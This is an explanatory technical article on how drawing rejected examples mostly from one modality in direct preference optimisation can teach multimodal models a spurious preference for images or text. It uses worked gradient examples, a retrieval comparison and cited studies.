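# How the choice of negative samples in direct preference optimisation can create spurious modality preferences in multimodal models

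## How DPO works and where modality enters a preference pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of examples, one chosen and one rejected. The rejected example is called the negative, and training raises the probability the model gives the chosen example relative to the negative. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate reward model to people's judgements and then trains the language model against it. Developers now also apply DPO to multimodal models, which take in text alongside other modalities, such as images, audio or video. When most of the negatives come from one modality, the model can lower its loss by learning to disfavour that modality, whatever the content.

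In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model to pick evidence for questions from a pool of text passages and photographs. The chosen item is a passage in half of the 1,000 training pairs and a photograph in the other half, but the rejected item is always a passage because the developer collected the rejected items by searching a text archive. A user then asks what year a town's bridge opened. The pool contains a passage that gives the year and a photograph of a different bridge, and the model picks the photograph.

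Every photograph in the training data was a chosen item, but only 500 of the 1,500 passages were. A model can therefore get many of the pairs right by marking passages down simply for being passages, even though no pair showed that photographs are good for dating bridges. Negatives of this kind are one-sided, meaning they come from one modality while the chosen items come from both.

### How text and images reach the model

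A model can only use such a shortcut if it can tell the modalities apart, and the usual design makes that easy. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes the standard design, which consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns an image into a series of vectors, and the connector, which can be as simple as one linear layer, maps them into the language model's input space. For text, *LatentLens* (2026) describes a tokeniser that splits the text into tokens and an embedding matrix that supplies a vector for each one. The language model receives the image and text vectors as a single sequence and generates its answer token by token.

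Different components turn a typed page and a photograph of the same page into different vectors. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) give these separate pathways as a reason not to assume that a model treats the two equally.

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places preference training after pre-training on simple material such as captioned images, and after instruction tuning on dialogues. A model may therefore favour one modality before DPO begins, so showing that the preference pairs caused the bias requires comparing the model before and after DPO.

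### The loss and the implicit reward

For a model that receives an image and a question, the DPO loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m, x)}\right)$$

where:

- $m$ is the image and $x$ is the question or instruction;
- $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one;
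- $\pi_\theta(y \mid m, x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable weights;
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, in practice usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain;
- $\beta$ is a positive number, often 0.1, which comes from a penalty for drifting away from the reference model;
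- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) illustrates conflicting evidence with the question "What colour is the sky?" A photograph shows a clear blue sky, and a passage describes the sky as overcast and grey. Suppose a developer makes "blue" the chosen response and "grey" the rejected one, and the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.20 and "grey" 0.10. After some training, the model gives them 0.30 and 0.05.

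The ratio for "blue" is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.405. The ratio for "grey" is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.693. With β at 0.1, the two terms inside the brackets are 0.041 and −0.069, which differ by 0.110. The logistic function of 0.110 is 0.527, so the loss is −log 0.527, or 0.640. Before training, both ratios were 1, the difference was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

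The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. It would have fallen by the same amount if "blue" had stayed at 0.20 and "grey" had dropped to a third of its original probability. Making the negative less likely is therefore enough to lower the loss, even when the model has learned nothing new about the chosen response.

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. In the example it is 0.041 for "blue" and −0.069 for "grey". The name comes from the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model. The best possible model for that goal has a known formula, and turning the formula round gives the reward in terms of the model:

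$$r(x, y) = \hat r(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the whole input, including the image, and $\hat r(x, y)$ is the implicit reward that this best possible model gives to response $y$. The partition function $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could give, and estimating it takes a great deal of computation. DPO avoids this by using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice. In this model, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same input, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

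Anything else that depends only on the input also cancels in the subtraction. For example, adding five points to the reward for every response to a question about the sky would not change the preferences between those responses. But a tendency to contradict the passage favours "blue" over "grey" for this input, so it depends on both the input and the response and does not cancel.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) classifies the DPO loss as a contrastive objective with two candidates. InfoNCE, the standard loss for training retrieval models, is also contrastive, which is why evidence from retrieval is relevant to DPO.

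### Response pairs, input pairs and candidate pairs

The DPO formula compares two rewards, and developers have built preference pairs whose two sides differ in several ways. The modality of the negative enters at a different place in each kind of pair.

A response pair has one input and two different responses, as in the sky example. Both responses are short pieces of text, so the relevant modality is the one from which the rejected answer was generated. In the example, the rejected answer "grey" is what a reader of the passage would answer without seeing the photograph. If the accompanying text supports most of the rejected answers in a dataset, going against the text lowers the loss, including on questions where the text is right.

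Response pairs can also express judgements about evidence. In *UniRank*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a model a query and one candidate, either text or an image, and ask whether the candidate is relevant. For hard negatives, which are irrelevant candidates that the model scored highly, "no" is the chosen response and "yes" the rejected one. For relevant candidates, the labels are reversed. Yang and colleagues use these pairs to train a separate reward model, not for DPO, but the pairs have the format DPO requires. The candidate's modality is then part of the input shared by both responses, but it can still bias the model. If nearly all the hard negatives were images, and few of the relevant candidates were, "no" would be the chosen response for most images. A habit of answering "no" to images does not cancel, for the same reason that a habit of contradicting the passage does not.

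An input pair has one response and two inputs. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) keeps the question and answer fixed and compares two images, and Yu and colleagues give blurring and pixelation as ways of producing the worse one. The altered part can also be text. In *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train models to write alt-text, the short image descriptions that blind and low-vision users rely on, from an image and the social media post around it. One term of their loss compares the original image with a transformed version, such as a rotated one. Another keeps the image and compares the original post with a different one chosen at random from the training set. The negative in an input pair has the modality of the part that the developer altered, so a dataset that only corrupts images has only image negatives.

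Input pairs also break the cancellation. The two sides have different inputs, so one reward contains $\beta \log Z(m, x)$ and the other $\beta \log Z(m', x)$, where $m'$ is the altered image. These terms need not be equal. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that existing methods drop both anyway. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes the uncancelled difference as an offset that shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each training example. If $Z$ for the original image were half of $Z$ for the altered one and β were 0.1, the missing term would be −0.07, against a difference of 0.11 in the sky example. Training on such pairs may still help, but the loss no longer follows from the derivation that justifies DPO.

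In a candidate pair, such as the bridge case, the two members are items of evidence. Chang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment*, though both members of their pairs are text. They train a reranker, a model that reorders search results, to find documents that help answer questions about images. For each candidate document, a frozen vision-language model tries to answer the question with that document as context. A document that leads to the right answer can become the chosen item, and one that leads to a wrong answer can become the rejected item. The reranker gives each document a score $s$, and $\log \sigma(s)$ replaces the log-probability in the DPO loss.

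Chang and colleagues' comparisons show how much the selection of chosen and rejected documents matters. On A-OKVQA, a set of visual questions that need outside knowledge, one of their two answering models reached 85.04% accuracy with the untrained reranker and 87.16% after DPO on these pairs. When they picked both documents at random and kept the same loss, accuracy fell to 83.63%. That last figure is an average of three runs that varied by more than a percentage point, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

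The negative's modality in a candidate pair is the form of the rejected item. Suppose a scoring model adds a fixed bonus to every passage for being text. If both items are passages, the bonus cancels, just as $Z(x)$ did, so changing it does not change the loss. If one is a photograph, the bonus remains in the score difference. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, prove the corresponding result for InfoNCE when all the candidates share a modality.

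The cancellation is exact only for raw scores. With the $\log \sigma(s)$ that Chang and colleagues use, two passages that score 2 and 0 differ by 0.57, but if both scores rise by 1, the difference shrinks to 0.26 because the function flattens at high scores. Pairs from a single modality can therefore still somewhat affect the general level of that modality's scores, depending on how the developer writes the loss.

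### When a modality preference is spurious

A spurious modality preference is a tendency to trust or select information because of its modality when the modality does not indicate whether the information is correct or relevant. The model in the bridge case has one. Some modality preferences are warranted, however, and these change with the question and the quality of the evidence. A photograph records the colour of a door directly, while a caption depends on what its writer noticed and remembered, so a model that trusts the photograph about colour is responding to a real difference in reliability. For the year a bridge opened, the passage is usually the better source.

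*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports that degrading the images given to a Qwen3 model shifted its answers sharply from the image to the conflicting text. This shift is broadly reasonable, because a degraded image is less reliable evidence.

Spurious modality preferences are hard to measure by counting a model's choices. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) uses a modality selection rate, the share of examples with conflicting modalities in which a model's answer follows a given modality. A high rate for text could mean that the model gives text too much weight, or that the text in those examples was clearer.

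Barua and colleagues separate the two possibilities. They measure how strongly a model leans towards each answer when it has only the passage, only the image, or neither, and then fit a simple rule to its behaviour when it has both:

$$s = w_T e_T + w_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the model's final lean towards the answer that the text supports, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the strengths of the text and image evidence, and $\pi_0$ is the lean without any evidence. The weights $w_T$ and $w_V$ measure how much the model relies on each modality, separately from how strong the particular evidence is. Barua and colleagues write these weights as β, but they are unrelated to the β in DPO. The rule predicted held-out behaviour well for three of the four models they tested and less well for the fourth, Gemma3-4B.

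On undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average between 1.4 and 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, because the passages state an answer outright while an image needs interpreting. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight it gave images. It still favoured the text on RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, because the text evidence there was almost three times as strong. Counting its answers on that set would suggest a bias towards text, although the fitted weights show a bias towards images.

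Unequal weights are not necessarily a fault either. If a model is overconfident when it has only an image, giving images less weight corrects that overconfidence.

A cleaner test keeps the content fixed and changes only its form. Lee and colleagues took passages that contradict what a model already believes and gave each one to the model as text or as an image of that text. They measured how often the model followed the passage in each form, and calculated the gap as the difference between the two rates divided by their sum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 43% in favour of the image on one of their two datasets, and the older LLaVA-vicuna-7B had a gap of 34% in favour of the text on the other. Most of the open models stayed within ten points of zero on both datasets.

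Since the words are the same, a difference in how readily the model follows them is good evidence of a spurious preference. A gap in favour of text is a little weaker as evidence, because the model may misread a rendered page. The test also does not identify which stage of training produced the gap.

### Avoiding a modality and ignoring it

Preference training can impair a model's use of a modality in two ways. The model may avoid the modality that the negatives come from, so that it still processes an item's content but scores the item lower because of its modality. Or it may ignore a modality, so that content in that modality has no influence on the result.

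In the bridge case, a bias against text can change how a passage ranks against a photograph without changing how passages rank against each other. If a sound model gives 3 points to any relevant item and 1 point to any irrelevant one, a model that avoids text might take 2.5 points off every passage. The right passage then scores 0.5 and ranks below the irrelevant photograph, which scores 1. This is the mistake in the opening example. The right passage still ranks above an irrelevant passage, which now scores −1.5, so a developer who tested the model only on passages would not notice the problem.

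A model that ignores text would give every passage the same score, say 2. It would still rank the right passage above the irrelevant photograph, but it could only choose among the passages at random.

Avoidance and ignoring also have different causes. Avoidance can arise when an item's modality predicts that it will be rejected, as it does with one-sided negatives. Ignoring can arise without that link, as long as the model can tell chosen from rejected responses without using the modality. If the rejected descriptions of a photograph are all vaguer or clumsier than the chosen ones, the model can tell them apart by wording alone, and the photograph adds nothing to the training signal. This can happen with real preference data. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing every image from a multimodal preference dataset left the benchmark score after DPO about the same.

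The two effects can look identical in a test where a photograph and a passage disagree, because a model that avoids text and a model that ignores it may both favour the photograph. Replacing the passage with a different one distinguishes them, because the passage's score changes if the model merely avoids text but not if the model ignores it.

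## How one-sided negatives train a modality preference

One-sided negatives create a modality preference because every mixed-modality pair pushes the model towards the same modality. In the bridge case, raising the scores of all photographs lowers the loss on the mixed pairs and leaves the loss on the text-only pairs unchanged, so no pair penalises the bias. The gradient of the DPO loss shows how fast the bias grows and what could stop it.

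### The gradient of the DPO loss

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right]$$

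where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The part in square brackets makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how wrong the model still is. Before training, both rewards are 0 and the weight is 0.5. In the sky example the rewards came to differ by 0.110, which brings the weight down to 0.473. It approaches 0 when the model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, and 1 when the model has them firmly the wrong way round.

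A real model has billions of weights, but two are enough to show how a modality preference forms. Suppose the difference between the two implicit rewards, known as the reward margin, is

$$M = a\,c + b\,d$$

where:

- $c$ is the content difference, which is +1 if the chosen item looks more relevant than the rejected one and −1 if it looks less relevant;
- $d$ is the modality difference, counting an image as 1 and text as 0, so it is +1 for an image chosen over text, −1 for text chosen over an image, and 0 for two items of the same modality;
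- $a$ and $b$ are the weights that the model gives to content and to modality.

A model with no modality preference has $b = 0$. With β set to 1, the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(M)$, and a training step changes the two weights in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = \sigma(-M)\,c \qquad\qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \sigma(-M)\,d$$

Since $\sigma(-M)$ is always positive, the update to $b$ has the same sign as $d$, and the content of the pair affects only the size of the update. Training on a pair in which an image was chosen over a passage therefore always raises $b$, even when the labeller chose the image purely for what it showed.

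*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses this model for any number of features. It assumes a log-linear policy, in which a weighted sum of a response's fixed features determines its probability. DPO then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses. At the start of training, the push on a spurious feature's weight is β/2 times the average difference in that feature.

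### A worked example

In the bridge case, half the chosen items are photographs, half are passages, and every rejected item is a passage. Suppose also that the content signal favours the chosen item in 80% of pairs, whatever that item's modality, so the training data contains four kinds of pair. The last two columns give the weight $\sigma(-M)$ at the start and after 20 training steps.

| Chosen over rejected | Content signal | Share of pairs | $c$ | $d$ | Weight at start | Weight after 20 steps |
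|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image over text | Right | 40% | +1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Image over text | Wrong | 10% | −1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Text over text | Right | 40% | +1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Text over text | Wrong | 10% | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Both $a$ and $b$ start at 0. The average content difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the first push on $a$ is half of that, 0.30. The average modality difference is 0.5, so the first push on $b$ is 0.25. The model therefore starts to learn the useless modality feature almost as fast as the useful content feature.

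The two weights then behave differently. Some pairs push $a$ up and others push it down, so it settles. Among the text-only pairs, the balance comes where $\sigma(a) = 0.8$, which gives $a = \ln 4 = 1.39$. No pair ever pushes $b$ down, so it keeps rising. With steps equal to the full gradient over all the pairs, the weights are:

| Training steps | $a$ (content) | $b$ (modality) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
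| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | about 6.2 |

A relevant passage scores $a$ and an irrelevant photograph scores $b$. By the fifth step, $b$ is larger than $a$, so the model ranks a photograph of the wrong bridge above the passage that gives the year. Experiments on retrieval models trained with InfoNCE have found the same pattern.

The developer would probably see this as progress, because accuracy on the training pairs rises. A model that used only content would order 80% of them correctly. Once $b$ exceeds $a$, the model orders every mixed pair correctly and still gets 80% of the text-only pairs right, for 90% overall. In use, the model would still pick the photograph from every mixed pair. If the right item is a photograph as often as a passage, it would be right half the time, compared with 80% for a model that used only content.

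If every negative were an image instead, $d$ would be −1 or 0 and the first push on $b$ would be −0.25. A relevant image scores $a + b$ and an irrelevant passage scores 0, so the passage scores higher once $b$ falls below $-a$, which again happens by the fifth step.

The same algebra applies to response pairs if $d$ records which modality each answer follows. In the sky example $d$ is +1, so training mostly on such pairs raises $b$.

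### How far the bias grows

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses the same kind of gradient to argue that DPO keeps raising the weight on a spurious feature during training. In the two-weight model, this is true only if the data contains no counterexamples. If 10% of the negatives were images, nine mixed pairs would favour the image for every one that favoured the text, and $b$ would settle at ln 9, or 2.20. This is still above $a$, which is 1.39, so an irrelevant photograph would still outrank a relevant passage. At least 20% of the negatives would have to be images for $b$ to settle no higher than $a$.

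The coefficient β does not bound $b$ either, although it comes from a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. A larger β makes the gradient shrink sooner as $b$ grows, but the gradient never reaches zero as long as the chosen response has the same modality in every mixed pair.

Moya and colleagues use an approximation that holds while margins are small to prove more generally that if a spurious feature differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, the best-fitting model will almost always give it some weight. With the example's numbers, the approximate optimum is $a = 0.73$ and $b = 1.56$. The exact loss has no finite optimum for $b$, so the approximation understates the problem here.

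Collecting more pairs in the same way does not help, because the bias comes from the make-up of the data. Moya and colleagues trained a language model with DPO to choose between pairs of hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size also correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on pairs like those in training and 64% of the time when the irrelevant details pointed the other way. They then added ties, which are pairs of equally good hotels with different irrelevant details and a winner picked at random. This raised accuracy on the second kind of pair to 87% and left accuracy on the first unchanged. Since the ties changed only the training data, this is good evidence that the make-up of the pairs caused most of the failure.

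A surface feature can have the same effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs in which the safer response was always the chosen one and usually contained more emojis. When they reversed the emoji pattern, a model trained with 500 randomly selected ties preferred the safer response only 59.3% of the time. Using the 500 ties on which the original model showed the strongest preference raised this to 68.4%.

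### Negatives that come from a fixed source

A developer who always takes the rejected item from a text archive has fixed its source, and with it the modality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study the equivalent practice in text-only DPO, where one language model writes all the chosen answers and a smaller one writes all the rejected answers. They derive how well a single feature predicts which answer is the chosen one:

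$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_w - p_l \rvert$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have the feature. In the bridge case, half the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones are images, so modality alone gives 75% accuracy, compared with 80% for the content signal.

Their experiments suggest that such shortcuts do harm. OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small language model, gained an average of 4.80 percentage points on four benchmarks after DPO on answers from many models, but lost an average of 0.14 points after DPO on datasets from single pairs of models. Yet models trained on single-pair data ordered their training pairs correctly about 27% more often, as a shortcut would produce. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting features, such as bold text, perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to maths questions.

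The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because a separate judge model ranked the many-model answers but not the single pairs. Curci and colleagues therefore also trained on answers from nine models without a judge. Three of the four models they trained improved more on this data than on single pairs, but less than on the judged data, so greater variety accounted for only part of the gap.

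Balanced totals can hide one-sided negatives. Suppose the negatives are all images for questions about history and all text for questions about animals. The two modalities might appear as negatives equally often across the whole dataset, but a model that can tell the topics apart could still learn to disfavour images for history questions and text for animal questions.

### The loss of content learning

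One-sided negatives can also leave the model worse at judging content. Once the model can rank a mixed pair correctly by modality, the weight $\sigma(-M)$ shrinks, and the pair contributes less to $a$. After 20 steps, the weight of a mixed pair whose content signal is right falls from 0.50 to 0.04.

The mixed pairs with a misleading content signal keep a weight of 0.31, because content and modality pull the margin in opposite directions. Although they are only a fifth of the mixed pairs, they now outweigh the rest, so the mixed pairs as a group push $a$ down. As a result, $a$ has reached only 1.16 after 20 steps, compared with the 1.36 it would have reached without a modality weight.

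In the example, the error in $a$ is temporary. As $b$ grows, the mixed pairs lose nearly all their influence, and the text-only pairs bring $a$ back to 1.39. If every chosen item were an image, there would be no text-only pairs, and $a$ would settle at ln 2, or 0.69, which is exactly half the correct weight for content.

A real model also has to learn separately what makes a photograph relevant and what makes a passage relevant. The bridge data contains no pairs of photographs, so the model can learn to judge photographs only from the mixed pairs, whose gradient fades. It may therefore favour photographs but be poor at telling relevant ones from irrelevant ones.

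In ordinary classifiers, researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case in which every example of a class has one feature and only some have a second. Both features identify the class perfectly, but the network learns the rarer one slowly, and its predictions remain uncertain for examples that have only that feature. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with 500 hidden units used only one of two axes to separate two classes. It used both after a small shift in the data meant that a straight line no longer separated the classes.

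The pairs that the shortcut cannot rank do not always make up for this. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) describes a model that used a shortcut for the examples where it worked and fitted noise to classify the rest. Its loss did not fall on new examples where the shortcut failed. The two-weight model cannot fail this way because it has no spare weights to memorise noise with. A large network has spare weights, so the text-only pairs in the bridge case might teach it less about content than the example suggests.

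### Easy negatives with large gradients

The account so far assumes that a pair with almost no loss has almost no gradient. Zhang, Cai and colleagues argue in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026) that this often fails in practice. They focus on easy negatives, which are rejected responses to which the model already assigns a very low probability.

The weight approaches 0 for extremely easy negatives, but for moderately easy ones $\sigma(M)$ might be between 0.8 and 0.99, which leaves a weight between 0.01 and 0.2. In a real model, this weight multiplies the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, an earlier version of the paper, that this gradient can be large and noisy, so the product may still be large enough to disturb training.

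The resulting update can also raise the probability of a response other than the chosen one. When an unlikely response is made even less likely, most of the freed probability goes to whichever response the model already favours. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain some of DPO's unexpected behaviour on responses that the model did not generate itself.

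Zhang and colleagues propose Cooling-Weighted DPO, which multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by

$$w_c = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a threshold and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. A response far below the threshold gets a weight near 0 and has almost no effect on training. Before this stage, the method fine-tunes the model on good captions with a mild penalty for overconfidence about the bad ones.

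In a test on 10,000 simple image captions, ordinary DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on a single token, compared with 50–60% for Cooling-Weighted DPO. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with ordinary DPO but stayed at 0.08–0.10 with Cooling-Weighted DPO. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 71.1% after ordinary DPO, 71.8% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 74.6% after Cooling-Weighted DPO.

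The cooling weight accounts for only part of that gain. The MMMU score was 73.6% with a fixed weight instead and 71.8% without the modified fine-tuning stage. Updating on all negatives, including the extremely easy ones, gave 73.4%, which supports the claim that such negatives do harm.

The argument about lost content learning still holds, though this finding complicates it. A pair that the model can already rank by modality alone may still change the model's weights considerably. However, a large update is useful only if it carries information about content, and Zhang and colleagues find that these updates mostly do not.

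Their remedy would not necessarily remove a modality preference either. The cooling weight depends on how unlikely the rejected response is, not on why it is unlikely. It could weaken the push on $b$ late in training, once the model gives text negatives a low probability, but by then the preference has formed. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their negatives were all text captions that GPT-4o had slightly altered.

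### When the argument applies

The model must be able to tell easily which modality an example uses, and separate encoders for images and text make this likely. Ease matters particularly for DPO. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) find that DPO learns a behaviour faster when the chosen and rejected examples are easier to tell apart.

Content must also be harder to use than modality, or less reliable. If the content signal in the example were right in every pair, the mixed pairs would increase $a$ and $b$ equally, and the text-only pairs would increase $a$ further. $a$ would then stay larger than $b$ throughout training, so a relevant passage would always outrank an irrelevant photograph.

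Finally, the modality differences must mostly have the same sign. If each negative comes from the same modality as its positive, $d$ is zero in every pair, so the pairs don't push $b$ in either direction. Balancing the numbers of positive and negative differences is less reliable, because Moya and colleagues show that a spurious feature can also gain weight by correlating with content. For example, if the text negatives are easy and the image negatives are hard, content alone gives only a small margin to the pairs in which text is chosen, so a bonus for text lowers the loss.

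Stopping early limits the drift. After four steps in the example, $b$ is 0.75 and $a$ is 0.76, so the ranking is still correct. Smaller updates make both weights change more slowly, which helps only if training stops at an earlier point in the drift. Zhang and colleagues decide when to stop by tracking the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses on held-out data. But if the held-out pairs have the same one-sided negatives as the training pairs, the results will keep improving as the bias grows. A developer would need held-out pairs in which images are sometimes the wrong choice.

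### What the two-weight model leaves out

In the two-weight model, text-only pairs have no direct effect on $b$. But a real network uses many of the same parameters for every input, so an update on one pair changes its behaviour on others. Zhang and colleagues describe this influence with a kernel, a matrix that measures how much an update on one example affects the model's output on another. Lowering the score of one rejected passage could lower the scores of passages in general, or only of similar ones. The modality preference could therefore be stronger or weaker than the two-weight model predicts.

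A language model generates its response token by token. Liu and colleagues express the probability of a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. A model's preference for one modality can therefore vary from token to token. For example, it might learn to follow the photograph when naming a colour and the passage when giving a date.

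DPO also combines the push towards the chosen response and the push away from the rejected one in a single update. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured the two separately during DPO in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. On prompts from outside the training distribution, the push away from rejected responses at first moved the model away from the answers it eventually gave, and moved it towards them only later in training. One-sided negatives might therefore affect responses to familiar and unfamiliar inputs at different stages of training.

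There is still some reason to trust the simple model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that several effects found in logistic models with fixed features, including the squeezing effect, also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models. The size of the harm is less predictable. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared DPO and two other training methods on data where 10% or 90% of the examples carried a spurious correlation, and found that performance often, but not always, suffered at 90%.

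None of these DPO experiments changes only the modality of the negatives, so the claim that models learn a modality preference from one-sided negatives is an inference. It is based on the gradient, which shows which way such negatives push a model, and on the tests with hotels and emojis, which show that language models trained with DPO pick up irrelevant features.

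## The same failure in contrastive retrieval training

Retrieval research has tested the effect of negatives' modality in a controlled experiment, which DPO research lacks. A retriever is a model that searches a collection for items relevant to a query. In *Universal Vision-Language Dense Retrieval*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2022) trained the same retriever several times, with a different mix of image and text negatives each time. Images made up 91.74% of its top ten results after training with only text negatives, and 1.97% after training with only image negatives. They used the InfoNCE loss, which has the same logistic form as the DPO loss when each query has one negative.

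### The InfoNCE loss

A typical retriever turns the query and each document into vectors, then scores each document by its cosine similarity to the query. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The highest-scoring documents appear first in the results.

For training, each query needs a relevant document, called the positive, and some irrelevant ones, the negatives. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, a 2018 paper, introduced InfoNCE, which treats the task as picking the positive out of the whole set:

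$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

where:

- $s^+$ is the similarity between the query and the positive;
- each $s_i^-$ is the similarity between the query and one of the negatives;
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a small positive number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts.

Suppose the passage that gives the bridge's opening year has a similarity of 0.32 to the question, another passage has 0.30, and a photograph of a different bridge has 0.27. With τ at 0.01, the value Liu and colleagues used, the right passage gets 87.6% of the total and the loss is 0.133. Adding 0.05 to the similarity of every photograph would raise the photograph of the wrong bridge to 0.32, level with the right passage.

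### From InfoNCE to DPO

With a single negative, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its top gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{s^+ - s^-}{\tau}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the same function of a difference between two scores. Implicit rewards take the place of the similarities divided by τ.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, use this correspondence to explain their method, SeVa. A vision-language model answers a question about an image, then answers it again from a distorted copy. The first answer becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one. Zhu and colleagues observe that InfoNCE with one negative matches the Bradley-Terry probability from which DPO starts. The main difference they identify is that contrastive training on images usually treats two distorted versions of a picture as a matching pair, whereas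 SeVa uses distortion to produce the negative, which is the rejected answer.

SeVa's appendix extends the argument to several rejected responses. It correctly starts by using a softmax over all the responses to define the chosen response's probability. However, the final formula subtracts the sum of the rejected rewards from the chosen reward inside the logistic function, which does not follow from the softmax. If there are two rejected responses and all three rewards are 0, the softmax gives the chosen response a probability of 1/3, but the formula gives 1/2. Adding 1 to all three rewards leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the formula's result to 0.27, so terms that depend only on the input no longer cancel. The mistake does not affect SeVa's experiments, which use one rejected response per pair.

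Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, derive the correct version for several negatives:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(-\log \sum_{l} e^{\hat r_l - \hat r_w}\right)$$

This is InfoNCE with implicit rewards as the scores, and it reduces to DPO when there is one negative. Its gradient divides the downward push among the negatives in proportion to $e^{\hat r_l}$, so the hardest negatives receive most of it. Equal numbers of text and image negatives therefore do not guarantee an equal push on the two modalities. If a query has one of each and the text negative's reward is higher by 2, the text negative receives 88% of the push.

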